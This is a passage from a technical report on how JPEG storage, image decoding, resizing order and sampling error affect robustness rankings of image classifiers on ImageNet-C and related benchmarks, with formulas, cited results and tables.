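5. **Quantisation.** It divides each coefficient by a number called a quantisation factor and rounds the result to the nearest whole number.
6. **Packing.** It shortens the resulting list of numbers without losing anything further.

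For a block with pixel values f(x, y), where x and y run from 0 to 7, the coefficient of the pattern with u half-waves across and v half-waves down is

F(u, v) = ¼ × C(u) × C(v) × Σ f(x, y) × cos((2x + 1)uπ/16) × cos((2y + 1)vπ/16)

Here C(0) is 1/√2, C is 1 for all other values, and the sum runs over the 64 pixels. If q is the quantisation factor for that pattern, the file stores round(F/q) and the decoder multiplies the stored number by q. With a factor of 20, for example, a coefficient of 47 is stored as 2 and decoded as 40.

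Encoders usually use larger quantisation factors for finer patterns than for coarser ones, and larger factors for colour than for brightness. Testers choose a quality factor between 1 and 100, which selects a ready-made table of the 64 quantisation factors, and rarely set those factors themselves. A higher quality factor means smaller quantisation factors and less loss.

### What compression does to noise

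Gaussian noise changes each pixel independently, so it contributes equally to all 64 patterns. If the noise in the brightness channel has a standard deviation of 10, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 255, the noise in each coefficient has the same standard deviation. Suppose a fine pattern has a quantisation factor of 40 and the original picture contributes nothing to it. Any value between −20 and 20 then rounds to zero, which removes the noise in this pattern from about 95% of blocks. In the other 5%, the value rounds to 40 or −40, which adds a regular ripple across the whole block. A coarse pattern with a factor of 2 keeps nearly all its noise.

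Much heavier noise mostly survives the rounding, because its coefficients are large compared with the factors, but subsampling still changes it. The 4:2:0 setting averages colour over blocks of four pixels, which halves the standard deviation of independent colour noise and turns it into blotches two pixels wide. A network that has learned to ignore independent noise in every pixel then receives a different kind of noise, although a person would hardly see the difference.

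JPEG compression can also add to the damage of corruptions that lower contrast. A coefficient of 60 with a quantization factor of 20 is stored as 3 and recovered exactly. If a contrast corruption first shrinks the coefficient to 6, dividing by 20 gives 0.3, which rounds to zero, and the detail is lost.

### What happened to a noise-trained network

Ford and colleagues tested the ordinary and the noise-trained Inception v3 networks from the fog example on corrupted images kept in memory and on the published JPEG files. The networks had similar accuracy on clean images, at 75.9% and 74.2%. Under the strongest Gaussian noise, the noise-trained network labelled 57% of images correctly in memory but only 10% on the published files. In one example, it labelled the uncompressed image of a space shuttle correctly with 99% confidence but labelled the compressed version a submarine.

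The table gives the percentage of images that each network labelled correctly, averaged over the five severity levels.

| Corruption | Ordinary, in memory | Noise-trained, in memory | Ordinary, on disk | Noise-trained, on disk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 40.3 | 67.5 | 36.6 | 40.3 |
| Shot noise | 38.7 | 67.5 | 34.3 | 38.8 |
| Impulse noise | 38.0 | 66.4 | 34.7 | 37.7 |
| Defocus blur | 40.3 | 43.4 | 31.1 | 32.9 |
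| Frosted-glass blur | 26.4 | 39.4 | 19.3 | 29.8 |
| Zoom blur | 31.6 | 33.0 | 30.1 | 33.1 |

Under Gaussian noise, the noise-trained network's lead over the ordinary network falls from 27.2 points to 3.7 when the corrupted images are saved as JPEG files. The noise-trained network loses 27.2 points of accuracy, and the ordinary network loses 3.7. Shot and impulse noise show the same pattern. The lead changes less under the blurs, and it grows slightly under zoom blur.

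The noise-trained network handles JPEG damage alone better than the ordinary network does, scoring 63.6% to 56.2% when the researchers applied the JPEG corruption in memory. It struggles when noise and compression are combined, which a tester could not have predicted from its results on each alone.

None of the six corruptions in the table changes the winner. A third network with 50% accuracy on both versions of the Gaussian noise images would rank below the noise-trained network on the images in memory and above it on the JPEG files. The two actual networks swap ranks under fog and contrast, as the severity results showed. The next table shows the noise-trained network's accuracy minus the ordinary network's, in percentage points.

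| Corruption and storage | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast, in memory | −1.7 | −2.8 | −6.3 | −13.4 | −6.9 |
| Contrast, on disk | +1.4 | +1.7 | +0.4 | −3.1 | −1.3 |
| Fog, in memory | −2.1 | −3.4 | −5.8 | −6.8 | −11.4 |
| Fog, on disk | +1.6 | +1.2 | +0.1 | −0.7 | −2.5 |

The ordinary network leads in all ten cells when the images are tested in memory, but six of those results reverse when they are tested as JPEG files. At the lightest contrast level, for example, it leads by 68.2% to 66.5% in memory and trails by 62.5% to 63.9% on the files. The reversal at fog level 3 is nearly a tie, since it depends on only 52 of 50,000 images. The overall winner on the files therefore depends on how the tester weights the levels.

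Compression hurts the ordinary network more than the noise-trained network on contrast and fog. The ordinary network loses about 9 points on average on contrast, compared with 3 for the noise-trained network, and about 8 on fog, compared with 2. A plausible reason is that training on noise teaches a network to rely less on fine detail, which compression removes from pale images.

The paper's overall averages are a poor measure of the effect of storage because they cover different corruptions in memory and on the files. Both leave out Gaussian noise, but the in-memory average covers 11 corruptions, while the average for the files also includes motion blur, snow and frost, which Ford and colleagues could not run in memory. On these averages, the noise-trained network leads by 52.6% to 45.0% in memory and by 42.7% to 38.8% on the files. If both averages instead cover the three noises, the three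 blurs in the table above, fog and contrast, equally weighted, the lead falls from about 11.2 points in memory to 3.3 on the files.

### Is compression the only cause?

Ford and colleagues attribute the fall from 57% to 10% entirely to compression artefacts, and their evidence includes a picture of how JPEG changes pure noise. Image size could also have contributed. ImageNet-C's standard images are 224 pixels square, whereas Inception v3 normally takes images 299 pixels square. Hendrycks and Dietterich offer a larger edition for Inception networks, but Ford and colleagues don't state which edition they used. If they enlarged the standard images, each pixel's noise would have spread over its neighbours, which could also have reduced the accuracy of a network trained on noise that is independent at each pixel.

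A tester can separate the two explanations by corrupting images in memory, then measuring accuracy on them before and after saving them as JPEGs and reading them back, with nothing else changed. Any difference in accuracy would then come from the file format.

The evidence also covers only one architecture and one way of training. It is a strong reason to check the storage format when a ranking includes models trained on noise. Models with ordinary training lose 1.5 to 9.2 points in the table, which need not change their ranking if they all lose about the same amount.

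### Results on more models

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, accounted for storage format when they tested 204 ImageNet models. They counted each of 18 corruptions as two tests, one in memory and one on disk. They tested greyscale images only in memory and frosted-glass blur only on disk, for a total of 38 corruption tests. Each score is an average over the five severity levels.

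A chart in Taori and colleagues' appendix shows both versions for some of these models. They include several ResNet-50 networks, each trained on one or more of the ImageNet-C corruptions, and the two strongest models in the study, one trained on the standard ImageNet images and one on more data. Taori and colleagues cite the chart as evidence that JPEG compression can affect accuracy significantly. They mainly conclude from it that training on one corruption seldom helps much with others.

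These results can't isolate the effect of JPEG compression, because the in-memory and on-disk tests also use different code. Taori and colleagues wrote their own fast versions of the corruptions for the in-memory tests, and used the same code to train the ResNet-50 networks. A network trained on their Gaussian noise was therefore tested on exactly that noise in memory, but on disk it was tested on compressed images with noise from another program. This gives the networks trained on corruptions an advantage in the in-memory tests that the two strongest models don't share.

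Taori and colleagues don't report how much the storage format changes the ranking of all 204 models. They have published their code and data, so anyone could calculate Kendall's tau between the in-memory and on-disk rankings for each of the 18 corruptions. A low tau for the noise corruptions and a high tau for the others would suggest that Ford and colleagues' result holds more widely, although the difference in code might also affect the rankings.

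For ImageNet-V2, the newer set of ordinary photographs, they tested models by default on a version encoded with JPEG settings similar to those of the original ImageNet. Compression was therefore similar in both sets, so a drop in accuracy was less likely to come from the file format.

### Whether to use the published files

Hendrycks and Dietterich say on the web page for their code that they "strongly" prefer the published JPEG files to computing corruptions in memory, because evaluation is then "deterministic and consistent". Everyone who downloads the files gets the same fog clouds and noise, without having to match seeds or software versions. They also don't have to install the software that the code depends on. Ford and colleagues couldn't run three of the corruptions because they had trouble installing some of it.

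The drawback of the JPEG files is that they add one encoder's artefacts to every result. If all testers use them, their rankings will agree, but those rankings may hold only for compressed images. Training a model on noise could produce a gain of nearly 30 points on images corrupted in memory, yet a developer testing on the files could conclude that the method barely works. A buyer can't tell from the agreement between testers which of these results applies to their camera.

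Whether the saved JPEG files or the in-memory images better match real use depends on what happens to a picture between the sensor and the model. A phone usually compresses a photo after the sensor has added noise, so a service that classifies uploaded photos receives images that were compressed after the noise was added, as in the ImageNet-C files. A robot may pass its camera's output straight to its classifier, in which case the in-memory results better reflect how it operates.

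Testers can keep the images fixed without adding JPEG artefacts by saving them in a lossless format. Hendrycks and Dietterich did this for CIFAR-10-C, which they released as arrays of pixel values. Doing the same for ImageNet-C is harder because of its size. An uncompressed image 224 pixels square takes about 150 kilobytes, so ImageNet-C's 3.75 million images would need about 565 gigabytes, compared with about 2.3 gigabytes for the 15 corruptions of CIFAR-10-C. Lossless compression saves little space on noisy images, because random values have no patterns to compress.

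The two formats also make the small and large benchmarks harder to compare. In Ford and colleagues' tests, noise training improved accuracy under shot noise by 32.5 points on CIFAR-10-C and by 28.8 points on ImageNet-C when the corruptions were applied in memory, but by only 4.5 points on the published ImageNet-C JPEGs. Someone who saw only the results on published data might attribute the difference between the benchmarks to image size.

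### Quality settings and encoder versions

Testers who save their own corrupted images must also choose an encoder and its settings. Reporting only the quality factor isn't enough for others to reproduce the compression. *Errorless Robust JPEG Steganography using Outputs of JPEG Coders* (2022) explains that the same quality factor corresponds to different quantisation tables in different encoders. The widely used library libjpeg follows the relationship proposed in the JPEG standard, while mozjpeg, an encoder designed for smaller web files, has its own tables. Two testers could therefore both report a quality factor of 85 but discard different amounts of detail.

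Even with one encoder, the same setting damages some images more than others. *The JPEG XL Image Coding System* (2025) describes a test in which people rated the quality of compressed versions of 250 source images. At intermediate settings of the mozjpeg encoder, the ratings for a single setting had a standard deviation of slightly more than 6 points across images.

Lower JPEG quality settings reduce accuracy more. *Analyzing and Mitigating JPEG Compression Defects in Deep Learning* (Ehrlich, 2021) describes earlier work in which every model tested did worse on low-quality JPEGs, although models that recognise objects were less affected than those that detect manipulated images. If some models lose more accuracy than others, the quality setting can change their ranking, as a severity level can.

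The version of the encoder makes a much smaller difference. Beneš and colleagues compressed 1,000 colour images with 13 versions of libjpeg, released between 1998 and 2022, and with a faster variant called libjpeg-turbo. At default settings, the 14 programs fell into three groups that produced different output:

- version 6b and libjpeg-turbo
- versions 7 to 9d
- version 9e

Between any two groups, at least 993 of the 1,000 images differed, but in the median image only 0.09% to 0.46% of the coefficients did, depending on which groups were compared. All versions produced identical greyscale images, and without chroma subsampling only version 9e differed from the rest. The differences at default settings therefore come from how the versions handle colour.

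Libjpeg also has three ways of calculating the cosine transform, which trade accuracy for speed, and Beneš and colleagues found that they gave significantly different output within any one version. *Finding Incompatible Blocks for Reliable JPEG Steganalysis* (2024) notes that rounding can also depend on the processor. Someone who regenerates ImageNet-C from the public code may therefore get slightly different files from the published ones, even with the same random draws. A change in under half a per cent of coefficients is unlikely to reorder models that are several points apart, but it could change the order in a near tie like the one at fog level 3.

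Saving at the highest quality factor, 100, reduces the loss but doesn't remove it, because the encoder still rounds even when every quantisation factor is 1. *High-Perceptual Quality JPEG Decoding via Posterior Sampling* (2022) found that libjpeg 9d did not return the exact original pixels in any configuration that included the colour conversion. Different programs can also decode the same file to slightly different pixels.

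Most studies of encoder versions come from image forensics, where investigators look for traces too faint to see. These studies measure changes in coefficients and pixels, and don't test whether the ranking of classifiers changes. There appears to be no published test of how an ImageNet-C ranking changes when only the quality factor, the subsampling or the encoder is varied.

### Storage in recent work

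Work from 2025 and 2026 still uses both published formats, JPEG files and pixel arrays. *Evaluating the Impact of Compression Techniques on the Robustness of CNNs* (2025) tests methods of shrinking ResNet-50, VGG-19 and MobileNetV2, using the corrupted datasets CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C. Because CIFAR-10-C comes as pixel arrays, JPEG storage can't explain the models' ranking on it. That ranking could still change on ImageNet-C, where JPEG storage adds compression artefacts to every image.

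The two noises that *SwordBench* keeps for its later experiments are among the three corruptions for which Ford and colleagues found that saving images as JPEG files had the largest effect, so anyone repeating the test needs the same version of the images. Using saved files instead of images corrupted in memory could also change the result of any comparison that includes even one network trained on noise. On these two noises, Ford and colleagues' noise-trained network lost more than 27 points when they switched to the saved files, while their ordinary network lost only about four.

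## Image decoding, resizing and the order of steps

Two testers can read the same saved file and still give their models different input values, because image libraries differ in how they carry out preprocessing, the steps between the file and the model. A change in preprocessing affects the clean error and every cell of the error table.

### From file to model input

Suppose a JPEG photo is 500 pixels wide and 375 high, and the model takes images 224 pixels square. A common recipe for ImageNet classifiers has six steps:

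1. Decoding turns the compressed file back into pixels, with one brightness channel and two colour channels.
2. Colour conversion turns these channels into red, green and blue values.
3. Resizing shrinks the photo until its shorter side is 256 pixels, which makes this one 341 by 256.
4. Cropping keeps the central 224 by 224 pixels.
5. Scaling divides the values, usually whole numbers from 0 to 255, by 255.
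6. Normalisation subtracts a fixed mean from each colour channel and usually divides by a fixed standard deviation.

The evaluation code in *imagenet v2* on GitHub resizes first and then crops, as in this example. *imagenet preprocessing*, also on GitHub, sets the shorter side to 128 pixels and all three channel means to zero; the values 123.68, 116.78 and 103.94 appear only in a comment. If a model was trained on images with those means subtracted, testing it with zero means shifts every pixel value it receives. Programs can also differ in where they crop. The resized photo in this example is 117 pixels wider than the crop, and because 117 is odd, two programs may place the crop one pixel apart.

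### Why libraries give different pixels

To decode a JPEG block, a program reverses the cosine transform. With the same symbols as in the encoding formula, each pixel is

f(x, y) = ¼ × Σ C(u) × C(v) × F(u, v) × cos((2x + 1)uπ/16) × cos((2y + 1)vπ/16)

where the sum runs over the 64 coefficients. Wang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise*, found that Pillow, OpenCV and FFmpeg, three widely used image programs, still produce different pixels from one file. They explain that some programs use a faster version of this calculation, which gives up a little accuracy. If one decoder arrives at 99.49 and another at 99.51, they output 99 and 100. Decoders also have to enlarge the colour channels, which JPEG usually stores at lower resolution, and can either copy each value or blend it with its neighbours.

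Colour conversion loses information through rounding. For example, under a common television standard, a pixel with red, green and blue values of 200, 100 and 50 has brightness and colour values that round to 123, 91 and 175. Converting these back gives 200, 101 and 50. The loss grows when the hardware also stores colour at reduced resolution, as many chips that speed up decoding do.

Resizing leaves more room for disagreement, because a program has to calculate pixel values at positions where the original has none. Nearest-neighbour resizing copies the closest original pixel. Bilinear resizing takes a weighted average of the four closest, and bicubic resizing uses 16. Wang and colleagues used the nearest-neighbour method to shrink an artificial 6 by 6 pixel pattern to 3 by 3. Pillow returned an entirely black image and OpenCV an entirely white one, because they round positions differently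 and so pick different pixels.

Pillow and OpenCV also differ in how their bilinear filters shrink a picture. Pillow widens the filter so that every original pixel contributes to the result. This is a form of antialiasing, which means smoothing an image before shrinking it so that fine detail doesn't turn into false patterns. OpenCV's filter uses only four original pixels for each new pixel, however much the picture shrinks. Defaults can also change between versions, so the same script can produce different model inputs after an upgrade. Torchvision, the image library that accompanies PyTorch, has smoothed numerical arrays by default when shrinking them since version 0.17, but earlier versions did so only on request.

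### How much accuracy changes

Wang and colleagues built ImageNet-S to measure these effects. It contains the ImageNet test photos processed with three decoders and six resize methods (nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic, each from Pillow and OpenCV). They varied one step at a time and saved the results as arrays so that storage added no loss. They then tested 13 classifiers.

Switching among Pillow, OpenCV and FFmpeg changed no classifier's accuracy by more than 0.04 percentage points, or 20 of the 50,000 photos. A fourth decoder, NVIDIA's DALI, gave accuracies 0.7 to 2.0 points higher. The resizing method mattered more than the choice among the first three decoders. Compared with Pillow's bilinear filter, Pillow's nearest-neighbour method lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 1.2 points, and OpenCV's bilinear filter raised it by 0.4 to 0.9 points.

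Only one of the 78 pairs of classifiers changed order under any of these methods. RegNetX-800M leads ResNet-34 by 0.16 points with Pillow's bilinear filter and trails it by 0.03 points, or 15 photos, with Pillow's nearest-neighbour method. Kendall's tau between the two rankings is 0.97.

*SysNoise* (2023) extends the comparison to 26 classifiers, including vision transformers, and to 11 resize methods. It also tests converting images from red, green and blue to the television format and back. The table gives the accuracy lost relative to each classifier's accuracy with DALI, which had prepared its training images. Where there are several alternatives, the loss is averaged over them. The last two columns are calculated from the published accuracies and losses.

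| What changes | Accuracy lost, in points | Pairs reversed, of 325 | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder | 0.11 to 1.98 | 4 | 0.98 |
| Resize method | 0.21 to 4.02 | 8 | 0.95 |
| Colour conversion | 0.05 to 1.21 | 1 | 0.99 |

ViT-Base, the largest of the original vision transformers in the study, stays first in all three cases, but some other models swap places. EfficientNet-B0 leads ResNet-50 76.8% to 76.4% before the resize method changes and trails it 75.1% to 75.6% afterwards. Colour conversion lowers the accuracy of the convolutional networks by at most 0.26 points, but that of the transformers by between 0.46 and 1.21. As a result, Swin-Base, a transformer, goes from 0.1 points ahead of EfficientNet-B4 to 0.7 points behind.

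The decoder and resize losses overlap, so a tester shouldn't add them. For four MobileNetV2 networks, the results in *SysNoise* match those of Wang and colleagues to two decimal places, so comparing them shows what each loss includes. The smallest network scores 64.94% with DALI and 62.94% with OpenCV's decoder followed by Pillow's bilinear filter. This 2.00-point drop is its largest decoder loss, and it is also included in the resize results for Pillow's bilinear filter. DALI seems to have done both decoding and resizing in the starting condition, so part of the "decoder" loss may come from resizing.

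*SysNoise* also combines these changes with others inside the model, such as rounding its numbers to eight bits. With all the changes applied, ResNet-50 loses 3.95 points and scores 72.4%, still ahead of ResNet-34 at 69.3%. The paper describes ResNet-50 as falling below ResNet-34, but it uses ResNet-34's score from before the changes (73.6%).

*Robust ART* (Tang, Gong and colleagues, 2021) trained 49 architectures as similarly as possible and tested them on both ImageNet-S and ImageNet-C. Its preprocessing score is the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across decoders and resize methods, negated so that higher is better. The top five models on this score are EfficientNet-B4, DenseNet-201, ResNeXt-50, ResNeXt-101 and ResNet-152. Only ResNeXt-101 and ResNet-152 are also in the top five on ImageNet-C.

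The two scores measure different things, so that difference doesn't mean preprocessing reversed a ranking. Like relative mCE, the stability score can favour an inaccurate model. A model with 60% accuracy under every resize method gets a perfect score, while one whose accuracy varies between 78% and 80% scores worse.

None of the three papers reports how closely model rankings agree across preprocessing methods. They test decoders and resize methods on uncorrupted photos, so the reversals counted above are in clean accuracy. The effect on a corruption ranking could be larger, because resizing changes the corruption itself, as the noise calculations below show.

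### Mismatch with training

A model can lose accuracy under a new resize method for two reasons. The method may discard information that any model would need, or the model may have learned from images that looked slightly different. An experiment by Wang and colleagues can separate the two. They trained seven ResNet-50s, one with each of six resize methods and one with a random mixture, then tested every network with every method. The table shows the percentage of photos labelled correctly under three of the test methods.

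| Resize method in training | Tested with Pillow bilinear | Tested with Pillow nearest | Tested with OpenCV bilinear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pillow bilinear | 76.6 | 72.2 | 75.3 |
| Pillow bicubic | 76.3 | 72.8 | 75.8 |
| OpenCV bicubic | 76.2 | 72.8 | 75.7 |
| Random mixture | 76.2 | 75.9 | 76.4 |
| OpenCV bilinear | 75.8 | 75.3 | 76.7 |
| Pillow nearest | 74.9 | 76.0 | 76.0 |
| OpenCV nearest | 74.8 | 76.3 | 76.1 |

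The networks share an architecture and differ only in how their training images were resized. The one trained with Pillow's bilinear filter ranks first when tested with that filter and last when tested with Pillow's nearest-neighbour method. Between these two tests, 19 of the 21 pairs of networks change order, for a tau of −0.81.

The first network drops 4.4 points when nearest-neighbour resizing replaces the filter it trained with. Most of that loss, about 3.8 points, comes from the mismatch between training and testing, because a network trained and tested with nearest-neighbour resizing scores only 0.6 points below the first network's best result.

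The table contains only one network per method, so gaps of a few tenths of a point could come from chance in training. The two bicubic rows are also suspiciously similar. The network supposedly trained with OpenCV's bicubic filter scores 76.5% with Pillow's version but only 74.8% with OpenCV's, so the researchers may have trained both networks with Pillow. Neither problem could explain a four-point reversal.

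Decoders can produce the same kind of reversal. In a second comparison, a network trained on images decoded with Pillow scores 76.4% and one trained on images decoded with FFmpeg scores 75.7% when Pillow decodes the test images. When FFmpeg decodes them, the scores are 75.3% and 76.3%. This conflicts with the near-zero difference between Pillow and FFmpeg for the 13 classifiers, and the paper doesn't explain why.

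These results help explain why the 13 classifiers kept their order. Wang and colleagues state that all 13 were trained in the standard way with Pillow, but all did best with DALI, which *SysNoise* names as the training library for its own classifiers. Their ResNet-50 loses only 0.6 points when nearest-neighbour resizing replaces Pillow's bilinear filter, much like the network in the table trained with OpenCV's bilinear filter. If all 13 were trained with the same preprocessing, a change at test time would put them at a similar disadvantage. Public leaderboards collect models from many research groups, whose training pipelines may differ, so their rankings could be less stable.

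Training for robustness can also change how sensitive a model is to the resize method. Wang and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one. The ordinary network scored higher with Pillow's bilinear filter (75.6% to 73.7%) but lower with its nearest-neighbour method (70.6% to 71.4%). They conclude that adversarial training makes networks more stable across resize methods. *SysNoise* reports the opposite for its adversarially trained networks, so the effect seems to depend on the training details.

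In *SysNoise*, a ResNet-50 trained with AugMix, DeepAugment or related augmentation methods lost less accuracy when the image decoder differed from the one used in training, but more when the resize method differed. A resize mismatch could therefore make these methods' gains on a corruption leaderboard look smaller.

Training on a mixture of resize methods makes a network's accuracy depend much less on which method is used in testing. Across the six tests, the mixed network's accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.27 points, compared with 2.02 for the network trained with Pillow's bilinear filter, and is only 0.4 points lower than that network's when both are tested with that filter. A tester who receives finished models can't retrain them, but can run each one with its own training preprocessing and again with a shared alternative. If the models rank in the same order both times, a mismatch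 between training and testing preprocessing is unlikely to explain the ranking.

### Corrupting before or after resizing

Testers must also decide whether to add the corruption before or after resizing. This choice can have the same effect as changing the severity level, most clearly for noise. Averaging blocks of 2 by 2 pixels halves the standard deviation of independent noise (σ/√4 = σ/2), as chroma subsampling does to colour noise. Shrinking an image this way therefore reduces the noise's standard deviation from 0.18 to 0.09, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1.

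YAMLE, an open-source machine-learning library, includes an adapted copy of the ImageNet-C code with its settings. For images wider than 64 pixels, the five Gaussian noise levels are 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26 and 0.38. If a tester adds level 3 noise (0.18) to a photo and then halves its size, the noise falls to about 0.09, just above level 1, but the tester will still report it as level 3.

The resize method determines how much noise remains. These figures are calculated for noise that starts at 0.18, ignoring rounding and the limits at pure black and white.

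| Resize method | Noise after shrinking to half size | Noise after shrinking to quarter size |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Bilinear, always four pixels (OpenCV) | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Average of each block | 0.09 | 0.045 |
| Bilinear, widened filter (Pillow) | 0.056 | 0.030 |

At quarter size, the noise is six times as strong with the first method as with the last. Two testers who both add noise to full-size photos and then apply a "bilinear" resize can get noise levels that differ by a factor of three. Pillow's filter also makes the remaining noise similar in neighbouring pixels, because their averages include some of the same original pixels. As with JPEG storage, a model trained on noise is then tested on a different kind of noise from the one it was trained on.

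ImageNet-C avoids this in its standard form by applying the corruptions after the photos are at their final size. The ready-made PyPI package *ImageNet-C Corruption Functions* accepts images of 224 by 224 pixels. But a tester can undo the benefit by running the saved images through a script meant for ordinary photos. If that script resizes the shorter side to 256 pixels and crops back to 224, it enlarges each corrupted image and removes about 23% of its area. With bilinear resizing, the enlargement also blends neighbouring pixels, which reduces noise of 0.18 to about 0.12 on average, the amount used at level 2.

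If every model receives the same weakened noise, the ranking may change only as it would with a milder severity grid. For a buyer, the better order is the one the product uses. Sensor noise arises before a camera's software shrinks the picture, so adding noise at full resolution matches this more closely, provided the tester then uses the same resize method as the product. For transmission faults that occur after the image has been shrunk, the tester should resize first and then add the corruption.

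### Blur and larger input sizes

Blur width is set in pixels, so its effect depends on the size of the image. In YAMLE's copy of the code, defocus blur spreads each point over a disc with a radius of 3, 4, 6, 8 or 10 pixels for severity levels 1 to 5. The largest disc is 21 pixels across, which is about 9% of the width of a 224-pixel image but under 5% of a 448-pixel one. If a tester blurs the larger image at level 5 and then resizes it to 224 pixels, the radius shrinks to about 5 pixels, which is between levels 2 and 3.

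The library partly allows for this with separate settings for small images. A Gaussian blur with a width of 1 pixel is level 1 for images wider than 64 pixels, level 3 at exactly 64 pixels, and level 5 at 32 pixels or less. Above 64 pixels, however, the blur width at each level is fixed, so a photo 4,000 pixels wide gets the same blur in pixels as one 224 pixels wide.

This becomes a problem of fairness when the models in a ranking take inputs of different sizes. Tang and colleagues note that the EfficientNet models do, with 224 pixels for B0, 240 for B1 and 260 for B2. For a model that takes 448 pixels, a tester has two main options:

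- Corrupt the image at 224 pixels and enlarge it. Every model then gets the same damaged picture, but the larger model gains no real detail from its larger input. Blur covers the same share of the scene for both models, and the noise becomes smoother.
- Corrupt the image at 448 pixels. The larger model then gets the same noise per pixel, but with four times as many pixels to average over. Blur covers half as much of the scene's width, so this model has an easier test.

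The first option suits comparing how models handle a fixed set of corrupted images. The second may suit a buyer whose camera can supply the extra resolution, because the larger model would have that advantage in use. Mixing the two in one table would favour some models for reasons unrelated to how well they handle corruption.

Vision-language models make the comparison harder because their preprocessing varies more. Some shrink every picture to a fixed square, some cut large pictures into tiles, and others keep them close to their original size. A noisy photo 896 pixels square might reach one model unchanged and another at 224 pixels. By the calculation above, Pillow's bilinear filter would reduce the noise in the second model's input from 0.18 to 0.03, well below level 1. The second model could then rank higher because its resize step removed most of the noise, although resizing would also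 remove fine detail such as small print.

That is a real advantage for a buyer of the complete system, since the resize step comes with the model, but it confounds the comparison for a researcher who wants to know which network is more robust to noise. ImageNet-S, *SysNoise* and *Robust ART* tested no vision-language models, so the small effects they found on the rankings of older classifiers may not apply to these models.

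### One dataset name, several versions

The order of steps can change even in a dataset that keeps its name. TensorFlow Datasets, a collection of ready-made datasets for machine learning, includes a corrupted ImageNet called Imagenet2012Corrupted. Users supply the original photos, and the software generates the corrupted ones. Its version notes list three releases:

| Version | Notes |
|---|---|
| 0.0.1 | Initial dataset |
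| 3.1.0 (default) | Adds missing corruptions; fixes the order of cropping and resizing, and the file encoding |
| 5.0.0 | None |

A paper that names only the dataset could therefore have used images with a different crop, different compression or fewer corruptions. Fixing the random draws doesn't prevent this, because the same random noise on a different crop makes a different image. Regenerated images can therefore differ from the originals, although according to the dataset's description they should be the same.

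The notes don't describe the old order or how much the fix changed any model's accuracy, but the order can affect how much of the photo remains. If a program resizes the 500 by 375 photo first and then crops it, the final image shows about 328 by 328 original pixels. If it takes a 224-pixel crop first, the image shows less than half of that area, and everything in it looks almost one and a half times as large. An object near the edge could disappear.

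Copies of the corruption code can also come to differ. YAMLE's version replaces the original motion blur to avoid depending on another program. Its frosted-glass blur swaps all the pixels at once instead of one after another, so some pixel values appear twice and others are lost. Its frost function stops with an error on images wider than 64 pixels, and its fog function accepts only widths that are powers of two. Testing on standard 224-pixel-wide ImageNet images would therefore require repairing or omitting at least two of the 15 corruptions.

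Tang and colleagues generated their ImageNet-C images with the official code, so the images may not exactly match the published files. Before comparing model scores, testers can check for such differences by comparing checksums, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents. For images generated in memory, they can compare checksums of the final array that enters the model, which also reveals differences in decoding, resizing and cropping.

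## Random seeds, sampling error and tests of a ranking's stability

Even when two testers' checksums match, chance has helped to decide which model ranks first. It enters a corruption test in three places:

- the random draws that produce the corruption, such as which pixels turn black or white
- the choice of test photos, which stand for all the photos that a model might meet
- the training seed, which sets a network's starting weights and the order in which it sees its training images

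Even when matching checksums show that both testers used the same random draws and photos, other draws or photos might have produced a different ranking.

### The corruption's random draws

In the public code by Hendrycks and Dietterich, nine of the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions are random:

- Gaussian, shot and impulse noise draw new noise for every picture.
- Frosted-glass blur swaps neighbouring pixels at random.
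- Motion blur picks a random direction.
- Snow and fog generate new flakes and new clouds.
- Frost lays a random piece of a frost photograph over the picture.
- Elastic stretching moves parts of the picture by random amounts.

The other six (defocus blur, zoom blur, brightness, contrast, pixelation and JPEG compression) give the same result every time. Of the four tuning corruptions, speckle noise and spatter are random.

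With many photos, lucky and unlucky draws mostly cancel out. Suppose that, over all possible draws, a model has a chance pᵢ of labelling photo i correctly. If the tester makes new draws for the same N photos, the model's accuracy varies with a standard deviation of

√(Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) / N

If a fifth of the photos each have a 50% chance of being classified correctly (pᵢ = 0.5) and the random draw makes no difference to the rest, the standard deviation of accuracy across draws is 0.1 percentage points for 50,000 photos and 0.7 points for 1,000. A tester can also measure this standard deviation by repeating the test with new draws. Ford and colleagues ran ten trials for each point in their charts of accuracy under Gaussian noise and drew error bars of one standard deviation.

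Lucky and unlucky noise draws cancel out across photos only if each photo gets its own draw. If a program resets its random seed to the same value before every photo, all the photos get the same noise pattern, and a pattern that happens to suit one model helps it on all 50,000 photos.

TensorFlow fixes the random draws in its version of ImageNet-C. This removes a difference between testers, but the fixed draws are as arbitrary as any others. Reporting a seed may not be enough to reproduce a set of draws, because a random generator produces its numbers in sequence, so processing the photos in a different order changes the noise each one gets.

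### The sample of test photos

If a model labels a share p of N independent photos correctly, the standard error of its accuracy is

√(p(1 − p) / N)

For an accuracy of 50%, the standard error is 0.22 points with 50,000 photos, 0.5 points with 10,000 and 1.6 points with 1,000. The 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, so a test on 1,000 photos can't distinguish 50% from 53% for a single model. In the vision-language test described earlier, the worst-case scores of Molmo2-8B and InternVL3.5-4B differed by 11 questions out of 869, or 1.3 points, which is less than the standard error of either score (1.7 points).

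ImageNet-C has 3.75 million images, and putting that number into the formula gives a standard error of 0.026 points. This is far too small, because the images are 75 corrupted copies of each of 50,000 photos. A photo in which a dog is tiny and half hidden is likely to be hard under all 75 combinations of corruption and severity. If a model always got all 75 copies of a photo right or all 75 wrong, the copies would carry no more information than one image, and the standard error would be 0.22 points again.

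Real models fall between these extremes. If results on two copies of the same photo have an average correlation of ρ, the variance is 1 + 74ρ times what it would be for independent images. With a ρ of 0.3, the 75 copies give about as much information as three independent photos, and the standard error is 0.12 points. To get the standard error without estimating ρ, testers can calculate the share of each photo's 75 copies that the model labels correctly, then divide the standard deviation of these shares by √N.

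Comparing two models on the same photos makes the test more sensitive, because photos that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference between them. If a is the share of photos that only model A labels correctly and b the share that only model B does, the standard error of the difference is

√((a + b − (a − b)²) / N)

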